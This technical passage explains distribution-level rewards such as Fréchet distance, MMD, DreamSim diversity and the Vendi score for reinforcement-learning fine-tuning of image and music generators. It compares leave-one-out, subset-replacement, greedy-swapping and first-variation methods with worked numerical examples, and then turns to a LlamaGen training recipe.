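The error also depends on the generator, as Chong and Forsyth showed in 2020. For example, with one normally distributed feature, 64 samples, and an exactly known reference with standard deviation 1, a perfect generator gets an average distance of about 0.0236. A slightly collapsed generator, with a standard deviation of 0.98, gets about 0.0232 and appears better, because the mean of less varied samples is easier to estimate. With 50,000 samples, the perfect generator gets the lower distance.

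*HistoFID* (2026), a study of generated tissue images, controls for the error by using the same number of images in each comparison and in the baseline. This makes the values easier to compare but does not remove errors that depend on the generator. Chong and Forsyth proposed estimating the value FID would approach with unlimited images. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) notes that their method needed fewer images in experiments, though they did not prove how many it requires.

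According to Li and colleagues, calculating the Fréchet distance usually requires about 50,000 images, far more than one training step produces. A training reward based on it therefore has to use information from earlier steps or a large stored set of images. The distance also depends strongly on how the software resizes and prepares images, so a reference calculated with one program may not suit outputs processed with another.

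### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares individual samples instead of summarising each set by its mean and covariance. It uses a kernel $k$, a function that gives the similarity between two samples:

$$\text{MMD}^2(p,q) = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are independent samples from the generator's distribution $p$, and $y$ and $y'$ are independent samples from the reference distribution $q$. The value rises when generated samples resemble one another and falls when they resemble the reference samples. For characteristic kernels, the value is zero only if $p$ and $q$ are identical.

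Passaro and colleagues use a version based on distances:

$$\text{MMD}^2(p,q) = \mathbb{E}\|x-y\|^b - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}\|x-x'\|^b - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}\|y-y'\|^b$$

The exponent $b$ lies between 0 and 2 and is set to 1.75. The table compares two values of $b$ with the Fréchet distance for a standard normal reference. The three columns use different scales, so values can be compared only within a column.

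| Generated outputs | Fréchet distance | MMD² with b = 1 | MMD² with b = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the reference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half +1 and half −1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Always 0 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Right spread, shifted up by 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

MMD detects the two-value generator that the Fréchet distance misses. The exponent affects how much weight MMD gives to different faults. With $b = 1$, a shift of one standard deviation counts about as much as complete collapse. With $b = 1.75$, the shift counts nearly ten times as much as collapse. At $b = 2$, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the two means, so a loss of variety would not count at all. A developer who mainly wants to prevent collapse therefore has reason to try a lower exponent, although in Passaro and colleagues' GenEval experiments, training with $b = 1.75$ preserved more variety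 than using a KL penalty alone.

MMD also has an unbiased estimator, meaning that its errors average to zero for any number of samples, although a single estimate from a small group can still be far from the true value. Two established measures use this estimator. KID applies it to Inception features, and CMMD, which Jayasumana and colleagues proposed, applies it to CLIP features.

The extra training time comes from comparing samples in pairs. In Passaro and colleagues' experiments, each prompt had 24 generated images and 8 reference images, which makes 276 pairs of generated images and 192 generated-reference pairs. Training steps took about 9% longer than with a KL penalty alone. With the Fréchet distance, which used features from three networks and statistics computed in advance from 28,800 images, the increase was at most 3%.

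Researchers disagree about which measure suits training better. Li and colleagues chose FID because MMD can struggle with high-dimensional data and is sensitive to outliers, and they consider FID less computationally demanding and statistically more robust. The claim of robustness is hard to reconcile with FID's sample-size error, which is also worst in high dimensions. Passaro and colleagues compared the two approaches directly and found that MMD on latents tied with the Fréchet distance on every measure of drift. MMD preserved as much variety on GenEval but somewhat less in a text-rendering task.

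### Measures that reward spread without a target

Some distribution-level terms use no reference set and reward outputs for differing from one another. One of them measures these differences using features from DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgments of how similar two images look. DreamSim is sensitive to layout, pose and subject matter as well as colour and texture, which are the main things LPIPS, an older network of this type, responds to.

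DreamSim diversity is the average distance between pairs of images. The calculation scales each image's feature vector $z$ to length 1 and subtracts the cosine similarity of each pair from 1:

$$\text{Diversity} = \mathbb{E}[1 - z(x)^\top z(x')] = 1 - \|\mathbb{E}[z(x)]\|^2$$

The Vendi score estimates how many distinct kinds of output a set contains. The evaluator calculates the similarity of every pair in a set of $n$ outputs, puts the results in an $n \times n$ matrix, divides it by $n$ and finds its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1. The score is:

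$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The two measures respond differently as variety grows. The table gives their values for sets of 100 images, assuming that images of the same kind are identical and images of different kinds have a similarity of 0.

| Set of 100 images | Average pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 copies of one image | 0 | 1 |
| Two kinds, 90 and 10 images | 0.18 | 1.38 |
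| Two kinds, 50 images each | 0.50 | 2 |
| Ten kinds, 10 images each | 0.90 | 10 |
| 100 different images | 0.99 | 100 |

Increasing the number of kinds from ten to a hundred adds only 0.09 to the average distance but multiplies the Vendi score by ten. The average distance is therefore better for detecting severe collapse than for distinguishing between two fairly varied models. The Vendi score cannot exceed the number of outputs in the set, so a small training batch limits how much variety it can measure.

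Neither measure distinguishes useful variety from useless variety. The pretrained lighthouse model from the previous section made 50% photographs, 30% paintings and 20% sketches. If images of different kinds have a similarity of 0, the average pairwise distance is 0.62. Equal shares would raise it to 0.67. If the model also made meaningless coloured patterns, and each of the four kinds made up a quarter of its images, the distance would rise to 0.75.

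Bai and colleagues found that training a music model on the Vendi score alone raised that score by about 41%, but distorted the music and lowered its predicted aesthetic quality. When they instead chose at random between the Vendi score and the aesthetic score at each training step, both scores improved. A term that only pushes outputs apart therefore needs another reward that penalises bad outputs.

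Minimising MMD or the Fréchet distance spreads outputs apart when they are too similar, but also pulls them towards the reference. If the reference is the pretrained lighthouse model, both measures are lowest when the outputs keep the original proportions of 50%, 30% and 20%. Adding coloured patterns increases both measures, provided the features capture the patterns.

Passaro and colleagues observed this difference when they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text. DreamSim diversity produced the most varied images, scoring 0.224, compared with 0.213 for the Fréchet distance and 0.197 for MMD. It left drift at about 136, roughly the level of the best KL-only model, while MMD reduced it to about 125 and the Fréchet distance to about 121. Their pull towards the reference also slowed learning, and both needed a weaker KL penalty to reach the same reward.

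### The reference set

#### Real data

Baran et al. and Li et al. compare generated images with real ImageNet photographs. Using real photographs as the reference can correct faults in the pretrained model, because the distribution-matching term favours kinds of image that the model previously produced too rarely. The term also pushes the model to reproduce ImageNet's biases, such as its camera angles and its share of each subject.

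A reference set works best when it matches what users ask for. ImageNet photographs suit a generator that makes images of ImageNet classes. If the reference set for a text-to-image model contained only photographs, the distribution-matching term would penalize the model for producing sketches, even when users requested them.

Bai and colleagues tested a mismatch between the training prompts and the reference set. Their prompts came from the licensed collection of instrumental music on which they had trained the original model. When they used the same collection as the reference, training also brought the model's output on prompts from a second collection, Song Describer, closer to Song Describer's music. When they kept the original prompts but used Song Describer as the reference, they saw no such improvement. Song Describer was also smaller and less consistent in quality, so the mismatch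 may not be the only reason it gave poorer results elsewhere.

The variety of the reference set also matters. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) found that FID tends to track sample quality better when the reference images lie close together in feature space. When they were more scattered, FID could get worse even as the samples improved, so a broader reference set is not necessarily better for judging quality.

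#### A chosen set of examples

A developer can instead collect examples of the desired result. According to Passaro and colleagues, Miao and colleagues used MMD in 2024 to bring a generator closer to a curated set of images. Choosing examples may be easier than collecting thousands of human comparisons, but the distribution-matching term also discourages whatever the set leaves out. If a developer picks fifty attractive daytime photographs of lighthouses, the term discourages images of lighthouses at night.

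The reference examples need not be the same type of data as the outputs. CLAP places sounds and texts in one feature space, so Bai and colleagues could compare generated music with written descriptions. When the reference set was captions from the licensed collection, the trained model scored higher than the original on predicted aesthetic quality for 68.8% of prompts, compared with 58.3% when it was the recordings themselves. These quality scores came from a network trained on human ratings, not directly from listeners.

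Despite this gain, the model trained on captions was closer to the actual recordings in only 2.1% of subsets, as measured by CLAP. Matching the descriptions of a music collection is evidently different from matching its sound.

#### The pretrained model's own outputs

Passaro and colleagues use images from the pretrained model as the reference. Developers don't need to collect images and can generate references for any prompt. The distribution-matching term then measures only what fine-tuning has changed, not differences between the pretrained model and real photographs.

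The pretrained model's faults become part of the target. If the model draws 90% of nurses as women, the distribution-level term penalizes a change in either direction. If it often draws hands with six fingers, the term may also penalize correcting them, to the extent that its features capture the difference. Passaro and colleagues list the preservation of such biases as a limitation. The push to improve has to come from the preference score, which can conflict with the distribution-level term.

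The sampling settings also affect this reference. A reference generated with strong classifier-free guidance usually sets a lower target for variety than one generated with weak guidance. Passaro and colleagues generated their Fréchet reference with the same settings they used in training, including a guidance scale of 2.0. If the guidance scale had differed between the reference and the training samples, part of the distance between them would have come from guidance rather than fine-tuning.

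### All prompts together or each prompt separately

Pooling images from all prompts provides many samples for the measure, but can hide collapse within each prompt. Most of the variety in a mixed set of images comes from differences between subjects, such as dogs, bridges and teapots. A generator that always makes the same picture of each subject can therefore still produce a varied set.

Suppose a single feature has a variance of 9 between classes and 1 within each class. The total variance is 10. If the generator collapses to one image per class, the variance within classes disappears and the total falls to 9. The means stay the same, so the Fréchet distance for all classes together is:

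$$(\sqrt{10} - \sqrt{9})^2 \approx 0.026$$

Within each class, the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0, so the distance is $(1 - 0)^2 = 1$. The same collapse therefore produces a distance about 38 times as large when the evaluator measures each class separately.

A pooled measure can also miss a mismatch between prompts and images. If the generator drew cats for every dog prompt and dogs for every cat prompt, the set as a whole would look the same. CLIPScore or a preference model would have to detect the mistake.

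Measuring each prompt separately avoids these problems but leaves few samples for each calculation. With 24 images per prompt, Passaro and colleagues could estimate MMD and DreamSim diversity within each prompt, because these measures average similarities between pairs of images. They could not estimate a separate covariance matrix for each prompt.

For the Fréchet distance, they compromise by calculating the feature means over all prompts together but the variation within each prompt. To get the variation, they subtract each prompt's own mean from its images' features, calculate the variation that remains and average it over many prompts. The differences between dogs and bridges, for example, then no longer hide a loss of variety among the dogs.

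This compromise can miss changes that cancel out across prompts. If the variance falls from 1 to 0 for one prompt and rises from 1 to 2 for another, the average variance stays at 1. Likewise, if images for one prompt become brighter and images for another darken by the same amount, the overall mean brightness does not change. The method also no longer guarantees that the optimization problem has a single best solution.

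Bai and colleagues used another form of separate measurement, which they call per-song distance. They split one generated song into short pieces, calculated the mean and covariance of the pieces' features, and used a Fréchet distance to compare these with a whole reference collection. This is still a sample-level reward, because it depends on only one generated song. It encourages variety within a song, but a generator could repeat one high-scoring song without lowering its reward.

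Their results fit this distinction. Training on per-song distances lowered the Vendi score by 17.7% on average, while training on distances for whole sets of songs lowered it by only 3.2%.

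## Turning a set-level distance into a reward for each sample

The Fréchet distance and similar measures give one number for a whole set of samples. GRPO needs a reward for each sample, because it makes samples with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. If every sample in a set got the set's distance as its reward, all the advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

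A developer could generate many sets and compare their distances, but FID usually needs about 50,000 images per set. Even then, a low distance would not show which images had helped lower it.

Researchers have worked around this in four ways. They remove one sample at a time, replace a small part of a large set, sort samples into a better and a worse set, or use the derivative of the distance. A batch of four samples, each with a single feature, shows how these methods differ. The features are 2, 2, 2 and −2, and the reference has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The batch has mean 1 and standard deviation 1.73, so its Fréchet distance is:

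$$(1-0)^2 + (1.73-1)^2 \approx 1.54$$

The batch has too many high values. Changing one of the 2s to −2 would lower the distance to 1, so a useful reward should favour the −2.

### Leaving one sample out

Baran and colleagues remove a sample, recalculate the distance and use the change as that sample's reward:

$$r_i = \text{FD}(\text{batch without } i) - \text{FD}(\text{whole batch})$$

The reward is positive if the distance gets worse without the sample.

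| Sample removed | Mean of the rest | Standard deviation | Distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.73 | 1.54 | – |
| One of the 2s | 0.67 | 1.89 | 1.23 | −0.31 |
| The −2 | 2 | 0 | 5.00 | +3.46 |

Anyone implementing this from the paper should check the sign, because one sentence in the main text wrongly describes the reward as positive when leaving the sample out reduces the distance. The equations and the appendix use the sign shown here. With the opposite sign, training would push the model away from the reference.

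The calculation is quick because Baran and colleagues use the diagonal distance, which needs only each feature's sum and sum of squares over the set. To leave a sample out, the program subtracts that sample's feature values from the first sum and their squares from the second.

#### Adding a moving average

A single batch shows only what the model has just produced. If one batch contains only dogs and the next only cats, each looks collapsed, although the two together may be varied. Baran and colleagues therefore keep a moving average of each feature's mean and of its mean square:

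$$\mu_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mu_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\mu_{\text{batch}}$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so the current batch counts for half of the average, the previous batch for a quarter and the one before that for an eighth. To calculate a sample's reward, they remove the sample from the current batch, update the average with the remaining samples and compare the resulting distance with the distance they get with the full batch.

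The model's recent history can reverse the ranking of the four samples:

| Earlier outputs | Distance after the update | Reward for each 2 | Reward for −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not used (batch only) | 1.54 | −0.31 | +3.46 |
| Matched the reference | 0.50 | −0.09 | +0.55 |
| Were all −2 | 1.13 | +0.10 | −0.13 |

In the last row, the model has produced too many low values overall, so the 2s now help to correct the balance.

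#### The same method with MMD

Leave-one-out rewards also work with other measures. Miao and colleagues had already used them with MMD and their curated set of images in *Training Diffusion Models Towards Diverse Image Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), according to Passaro and colleagues.

With the distance-based MMD from the previous section and an exponent of 1, each of the three samples at 2 gets a reward of −0.33, and the sample at −2 gets +1.00.

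### Replacing part of a large set

Li and colleagues use a stored pool of generated images, so that each FID calculation has thousands of images behind it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Generate a pool of 5,000 images, with the same number from each class.
2. Choose 50 of them at random and replace them with 50 new images of the same classes.
3. Calculate the FID between the changed pool and 5,000 real images. The negative of this FID is the reward for all 50 new images.
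4. Do the same for other random subsets, then normalize the rewards across all of them.
5. Update the model using only the images with the highest 25% of advantages.

The current model generates a new pool every 10 training steps. Because step 2 keeps the classes the same, a subset cannot get a better reward just by containing easier classes.

Suppose the pool consists of the four example samples, and each new subset has two samples that replace two of the 2s in the original pool. Subset A contains 2 and −2, so the pool becomes 2, −2, 2 and −2, and its distance falls to 1. Subset B contains 2 and 2, so the pool doesn't change and its distance remains 1.54. The rewards are −1 and −1.54, which become advantages of +1 and −1.

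The 2 in subset A therefore gets an advantage of +1, while the identical samples in subset B get −1. When rewards are averaged over many random subsets, these effects of grouping cancel out, and samples that reduce the distance get higher rewards.

Li and colleagues also describe a use that avoids dividing credit between images. They train a small network to choose eight weights for combining eight saved versions of the generator, rather than changing the generator's parameters directly. The choice of weights is the action, and all the images from a combined model result from that one choice, so one set-level reward is enough.

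### Sorting samples into a better and a worse set

DRAGON, the method that Bai and colleagues applied to music, sorts samples into a better and a worse set instead of calculating a numerical reward for each one. It generates two batches from the same prompts with different random noise, and takes the batch with the better set-level reward as the initial better set. For each prompt in turn, it swaps the two samples between the sets and keeps the swap only if it improves the better set.

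Suppose the second batch has features −1, 3, 3 and 3. Its distance is 4.54, so the original batch, with a distance of 1.54, becomes the initial better set.

| Trial swap | Better set during the trial | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 2, 2, −2 | 1.54 | Starting point |
| First prompt: 2 for −1 | −1, 2, 2, −2 | 0.68 | Keep |
| Second prompt: 2 for 3 | −1, 3, 2, −2 | 1.38 | Reverse |
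| Third prompt: 2 for 3 | −1, 2, 3, −2 | 1.38 | Reverse |
| Fourth prompt: −2 for 3 | −1, 2, 2, 3 | 2.50 | Reverse |

The better set ends with a distance of 0.68. The worse set contains 2, 3, 3 and 3 and has a distance of 7.88.

Two of the 2s stay in the better set, although each had a negative leave-one-out reward in the original batch. Their only possible replacements were 3s, which would have increased the distance.

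No swap can make the better set worse, but a single pass may miss the best division. Whether a swap helps depends on which samples are already in the set, so the order of the prompts can affect the result.

The model then learns to make samples in the better set more likely and samples in the worse set less likely. The exact probability of a finished diffusion sample is unavailable, so Bai and colleagues use training losses originally developed for human preference data. Diffusion-DPO needs two samples for the same prompt, while Diffusion-KTO also accepts unpaired samples.

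### Using the first variation

Passaro and colleagues call their method Distributional Functional Rewards (DFR). Its reward for a sample is the negative of the distance's first variation, which is how quickly the distance changes as the model produces that sample slightly more often.

For a Fréchet distance with one feature $f$, the reward is:

$$r(x) = -\left[\,2(\mu-\mu_r)\,f + \left(1-\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma}\right)(f-\mu)^2\right]$$

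Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the generated samples, and $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are those of the reference. In the example, $1-\sigma_r/\sigma$ is $1 - 1/1.73$, or about 0.423. The rewards are:

- for each 2: $-[2 \times 1 \times 2 + 0.423 \times 1^2] = -4.42$
- for the −2: $-[2 \times 1 \times (-2) + 0.423 \times (-3)^2] = +0.20$

Only the difference between these rewards matters, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and the model can produce one sample more often only by producing others less often. Subtracting the average reward gives −1.15 for each 2 and +3.46 for the −2. The leave-one-out reward for the −2 was also +3.46, by coincidence.

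The difference between two outputs' rewards approximates how fast the distance falls as probability moves from the lower-reward output to the higher one. Suppose a model produces 2 in 75% of cases and −2 in 25%, the same proportions as in the batch. The two rewards differ by 4.62, so moving one percentage point of probability from 2 to −2 should lower the distance by about 0.046. The actual decrease is 0.045.

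The reward also changes as the model changes, unlike a preference score. If the model produced the samples 2 and −2 equally often, both would get a reward of −2, and neither would have an advantage.

#### What the two parts of the reward do

The first term of the formula corrects the mean. If the model's mean for a feature is too high, samples with high values of that feature get a lower reward.

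The second part corrects the spread. If the outputs vary too much, as they do here, the reward is lower for samples far from the mean. If they vary too little, the sign changes and those samples get a bonus. For a collapsed model with half the reference's standard deviation, the bonus equals the squared distance from the model's mean. A broken image could therefore get the same bonus as a good but unusual one whose features are equally far from the mean, so the preference score is needed to distinguish them.

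With many features, a matrix $G$ takes the place of $1-\sigma_r/\sigma$:

$$G = I - \Sigma_r^{1/2}\left(\Sigma_r^{1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma_r^{1/2}\right)^{-1/2}\Sigma_r^{1/2}$$

The reward becomes $-[2(\mu-\mu_r)^\top f + (f-\mu)^\top G (f-\mu)]$. This version also responds to changes in the correlations between features.

Because $G$ contains an inverse square root, a tiny estimation error in a feature that hardly varies can have a large effect on the rewards. For example, if the reference has a standard deviation of 0.01 in one direction but the estimate for the generator is 0.001, the corresponding entry of $G$ is $1 - 10 = -9$. Passaro and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing both covariance matrices with an equal variance in every direction, which they give a weight of 2%. If the average variance is 1, this changes the entry from −9 to almost 0.

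#### Why the feature network needs no gradient

The first variation lets a developer train with Inception features, for example, without calculating how each generator parameter affects the image, then the features, and finally the distance.

The features of any particular image are fixed. Changing the generator's parameters $\theta$ only changes how often the generator produces that image. Passaro and colleagues use this to write the direction that reduces the distance $\mathcal{R}$ as:

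$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{R}(p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\left[r(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

This is the standard policy-gradient formula, with $r(x)$ in place of a preference score. The feature network is needed only to calculate $r(x)$.

The reward depends on the model through $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but training does not need to differentiate it again. Similarly, if $p$ depends on $\theta$, the chain rule gives the derivative of $p^2$ as $2p$ times the derivative of $p$, with $2p$ taking its current value.

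Developers can therefore add the reward to existing reinforcement learning code. Passaro and colleagues centre it within each group, multiply it by a weight $\lambda$ and add it to the advantage from the main reward. They contrast their method with *Flow Density Control* (2025), which optimizes similar measures but uses the gradient of the reward. Their method does not need that gradient, and neither do the leave-one-out, replacement and swapping methods.

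#### Rewards from MMD and DreamSim

The first variation of the distance-based MMD gives the following reward:

$$r_{\text{MMD}}(x) = \mathbb{E}\|x-x'\|^b - \mathbb{E}\|x-y\|^b$$

The reward increases with a sample's distance from the model's other outputs, $x'$, and decreases with its distance from the reference samples, $y$.

For DreamSim diversity, the reward is the negative of a sample's average similarity to the other outputs:

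$$r_{\text{DS}}(x) = -\,z(x)^\top\,\mathbb{E}[z(x')]$$

As before, $z(x)$ is the feature vector scaled to length 1, which turns each 2 in the example into 1 and the −2 into −1. The reward is −0.33 for each 2 and +1.00 for the −2.

Both calculations leave the sample itself out of the average over outputs, because its zero distance from itself would otherwise count as evidence of poor variety.

| Reward | Each 2 | The −2 | Each 2, centred | The −2, centred |
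|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out Fréchet | −0.31 | +3.46 | −0.94 | +2.83 |
| First variation, Fréchet | −4.42 | +0.20 | −1.15 | +3.46 |
| First variation, MMD with b = 1 | −0.68 | +1.98 | −0.67 | +2.00 |
| First variation, DreamSim | −0.33 | +1.00 | −0.33 | +1.00 |

All four rewards rank the samples the same way. Each takes only two different values here, so dividing by the standard deviation would make the four rewards identical, at −0.58 and +1.73. The measures would differ on a more varied batch. For example, the DreamSim reward uses no reference set, so it cannot penalize a sample for being unlike the reference.

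The earlier lighthouse example shows how such a reward can counteract a preference score. With the preference score alone and $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal model produced 92% photographs, 7.5% paintings and 0.25% sketches. Suppose the developer adds the DreamSim reward with $\lambda = 0.5$, and that two images have a similarity of 1 if they are of the same kind and 0 otherwise. Each image's reward then falls by half the fraction of images that are of its kind. For photographs at 92%, this deduction would be 0.46, which is more than their lead of 0.2 over paintings.

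The ideal model now produces about 66% photographs, 31% paintings and 4% sketches. The average preference score falls from 0.98 to 0.92. The formula for the ideal distribution keeps its earlier form:

$$p^\star(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\exp\left(\frac{r(x)+\lambda\, r_{\text{DS}}(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

However, $r_{\text{DS}}$ now depends on $p^\star$, so the ideal shares appear on both sides of the equation they must satisfy. Training approaches them gradually by recalculating the reward from the current model's outputs.

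### How leave-one-out rewards relate to the first variation

Removing one of $N$ samples spreads its share of the probability over the rest. In a large batch this change is small, so a derivative can approximate its effect on the distance. Passaro and colleagues show that the leave-one-out reward is then approximately the centred first variation divided by $N-1$.

The approximation can be poor in a small batch. The table compares the original four samples with a batch of 400 in the same proportions.

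| Batch | Leave-one-out, each 2 | Approximation | Leave-one-out, each −2 | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three 2s, one −2 | −0.31 | −0.38 | +3.46 | +1.15 |
| 300 2s, 100 −2s | −0.00289 | −0.00289 | +0.00873 | +0.00868 |

In the small batch, removing the −2 takes away a quarter of the samples and all of the variation, so the approximation gives only a third of the true reward. In the larger batch, the approximation is close to the true reward.

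The leave-one-out rewards are also far smaller in the larger batch. Doubling the batch size roughly halves them, so a developer may have to increase their weight if the code adds them to preference scores before normalizing.

For MMD, leaving one out and the first variation agree more closely, even in small groups, because MMD is built from averages over pairs. With 24 samples, leaving one out divides the term that pushes samples apart by 22 and the term that pulls them towards the reference by 23, while the first variation gives both terms the same weight.

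### Credit, noise and cost

The four methods differ in how precisely they assign credit and in how many samples they use to calculate the distance.

| Method | What each sample gets | Samples used for the distance | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out FID, Baran and colleagues | Its own reward | Batch of 64 or 144, depending on the model, plus a moving average | About 0.03 seconds in a 57-second step |
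| Subset replacement, Li and colleagues | A reward shared by 50 images | Pool of 5,000 | 8% of step time, plus about 4.6% for new pools |
| Greedy swapping, Bai and colleagues | A place in the better or worse set | Two batches | One new set-level calculation for each pair |
| First variation, Passaro and colleagues | Its own reward | 24 images per prompt, or a moving average for the Fréchet distance | At most 3% for Fréchet and DreamSim, about 9% for MMD |

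The reported times come from different models and hardware, so they show only the approximate size of each cost.

#### Credit

Leave-one-out and first-variation rewards can reflect how much each sample helps. Greedy swapping loses this information because a swap that improves the distance by 0.001 changes the two sets in the same way as one that improves it by 1.

Subset replacement gives the least precise credit. If 50 images contribute independently and about equally to the variation in the shared reward, each image's contribution has a correlation of only about $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.14, with that reward. The model can still learn from this signal, but it needs many more samples than it would with separate rewards of the same quality. A smaller subset makes the credit more precise. Li and colleagues tried subsets of 50, 100 and 200, and 50 gave the best FID after 100 training steps.

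#### Noise

With leave-one-out rewards and the first variation, an error in the estimated mean affects every sample in the batch. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the model matches the reference perfectly. The average of 144 samples will typically be about 0.08 too high or too low by chance. The rewards then discourage samples on one side, although nothing needs correcting.

Baran and colleagues' moving average reduces the typical error to about 0.05, as much as a batch three times as large would. In their test, it gave a slightly better FID than the current batch alone (3.83 compared with 4.06). Passaro and colleagues use a much longer average for the Fréchet distance, in which each new batch counts for only 5%. This reduces noise about as much as a batch 39 times as large, as long as the model changes little. But the average responds slowly. Half of its weight comes from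 outputs more than about 13 steps old, so it can keep penalizing a fault that the model has already corrected.

Small batches also bias the leave-one-out reward, which can make training favour a slight loss of variety. The distance without a sample does not depend on that sample, so it serves only as a baseline. If the reward uses only the batch, the average update therefore lowers the expected distance of a batch of that size, ignoring normalization and clipping. As the previous section explained, a slightly collapsed model can have a lower expected distance than a perfect one when the batch has only 64 samples.

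Li and colleagues measured the noise in their method and concluded that the reward was stable. Changing which images they replaced altered the FID by only 0.14% within a step, while the reward varied by 4.67% over 450 training steps. This comparison is not very informative, because the larger figure includes the model's improvement during training, while the advantages depend on differences between subsets within the same step.

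Those differences are small too. With 50 replaced images, the FID varied by 0.28% within a step, or roughly 0.04 to 0.06 points at the FID values in their training run. Normalization enlarges these differences whether they come from image quality or from chance, so the low percentages do not measure how much of the reward is useful signal. SiT-XL/2's FID fell during training, which is better evidence that the signal was useful.

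#### Batch and pool size

A pool of 5,000 samples is large enough to estimate a full covariance matrix for 2,048 Inception features, but a batch of 144 is too small. Baran and colleagues avoid this problem by using the diagonal distance, while Passaro and colleagues combine a moving average with the adjustment to the covariance matrices.

A larger pool gives a better estimate of the distance, but each subset then changes it less. Li and colleagues compared pools of 2,500, 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 images and chose 5,000 as a compromise. Results generally improved with size, but 7,500 did worse than the smaller pools, perhaps partly because of differences between training runs.

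The pool also becomes outdated as the model changes. Replacing it every 10 steps gave a better final result than replacing it every 5 or 20. A balanced pool is harder to build for a text-to-image model. Li and colleagues used ImageNet's fixed classes to balance theirs, and they note that open-ended prompts provide no such list.

#### Computing cost

The time needed to compute leave-one-out FID depends mostly on whether it uses the full covariance matrix or only the diagonal. When Baran and colleagues reduced the Inception features from 2,048 to 128, the diagonal version took about 0.03 seconds per step and the full version about 0.55 seconds. With all 2,048 features, the diagonal version still took about 0.03 seconds, compared with 11.2 seconds for HPSv2.

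The first variation is better suited to the full Fréchet distance. Leaving out each sample in turn changes the covariance matrix, so a direct calculation needs a new matrix square root for each sample. With the first variation, the program calculates $G$ once and uses it for the whole batch.

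## A complete recipe tested: CLIPScore, HPSv2 and a Fréchet term

Baran and colleagues added their leave-one-out reward to two sample-level scores, CLIPScore and HPSv2, and fine-tuned image generators on the sum. They also trained one of the generators with different parts of the recipe removed, which roughly shows how much each part contributes.

### The training recipe

Most of the experiments use LlamaGen, a family of autoregressive generators that *Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion* (2024) introduced. Its B model has 111 million parameters, L has 343 million and XL has 775 million. Baran and colleagues also trained VQGAN, an older autoregressive generator. All four models make ImageNet pictures from a class label.

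For LlamaGen-B and L, each training step uses 144 images, 12 for each of 12 classes. The batch size for XL and VQGAN is 64. CLIPScore and HPSv2 need text, so the program turns each class label into a prompt such as "a photo of goldfish". Each image's reward is the sum of its CLIPScore, its HPSv2 score and its leave-one-out FID reward, each with a weight of 1.0. Despite the equal weights, the reward that varies most within a group has the largest effect on the advantages.

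Each model trained for 600 steps on four Nvidia A100 GPUs, which took 10 to 14 hours. In a timing test on a single GPU, generating 144 images took about 43.4 seconds of a 57-second step. HPSv2 took most of the rest, and the Fréchet reward added almost no time.

#### The KL penalty

The KL weight is 3.0, which looks very strong next to the values of 0.1 and 1 in the earlier examples. The scales differ, however. Before comparing the fine-tuned and pretrained models, the training algorithm averages the log-probability over all the codes in an image. If $\Delta$ is the pretrained model's average minus the fine-tuned model's, the penalty before weighting is:

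$$e^{\Delta} - \Delta - 1$$

Suppose the fine-tuned model gives each of an image's 256 codes a 10% higher probability than the pretrained model did. Then $\Delta$ is −0.095, and the penalty is 0.0044, or about 0.013 after multiplying by 3.0. The whole image, however, has become $1.1^{256}$, or about 40 billion, times as probable. The equation in the paper's main text uses this whole-image probability, which would give a penalty of about 23 before weighting. A developer therefore needs to check whether other code averages or sums the log-probabilities before reusing the value 3.0 there.

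#### The entropy bonus

The recipe also includes a bonus for entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next code. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and about 9.7 when all 16,384 codes are equally likely. The training loss subtracts the average entropy times a small coefficient, so spreading probability over several codes lowers the loss.

The program adjusts this coefficient during training, raising it when entropy falls too far below a target and lowering it when entropy rises too far above. The target is 10% higher than the pretrained model's entropy, so besides preventing a collapse, the bonus encourages the model to choose its codes more randomly than it did before fine-tuning.

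### Results with and without guidance

The table gives each value before and after fine-tuning. Baran and colleagues used the same guidance scale in training and testing, so the rows without guidance come from separately trained models.

| Model | Guidance scale | FID | Inception Score | CLIPScore | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen-B | 1.5 | 7.06 → 6.31 | 119.52 → 163.37 | 0.2262 → 0.2347 | 0.74 → 0.82 | 0.61 → 0.54 |
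| LlamaGen-L | 1.5 | 4.64 → 3.83 | 196.78 → 215.90 | 0.2350 → 0.2360 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.63 → 0.63 |
| LlamaGen-XL | 1.5 | 3.96 → 3.82 | 187.75 → 195.58 | 0.2346 → 0.2370 | 0.74 → 0.77 | 0.67 → 0.67 |
| LlamaGen-B | Off | 20.89 → 8.91 | 47.96 → 112.83 | 0.2082 → 0.2304 | 0.47 → 0.78 | 0.46 → 0.54 |
| LlamaGen-L | Off | 10.24 → 5.12 | 82.38 → 143.32 | 0.2200 → 0.2325 | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.48 → 0.63 |
| LlamaGen-XL | Off | 12.66 → 4.55 | 78.02 → 148.16 | 0.2192 → 0.2305 | 0.60 → 0.74 | 0.74 → 0.68 |

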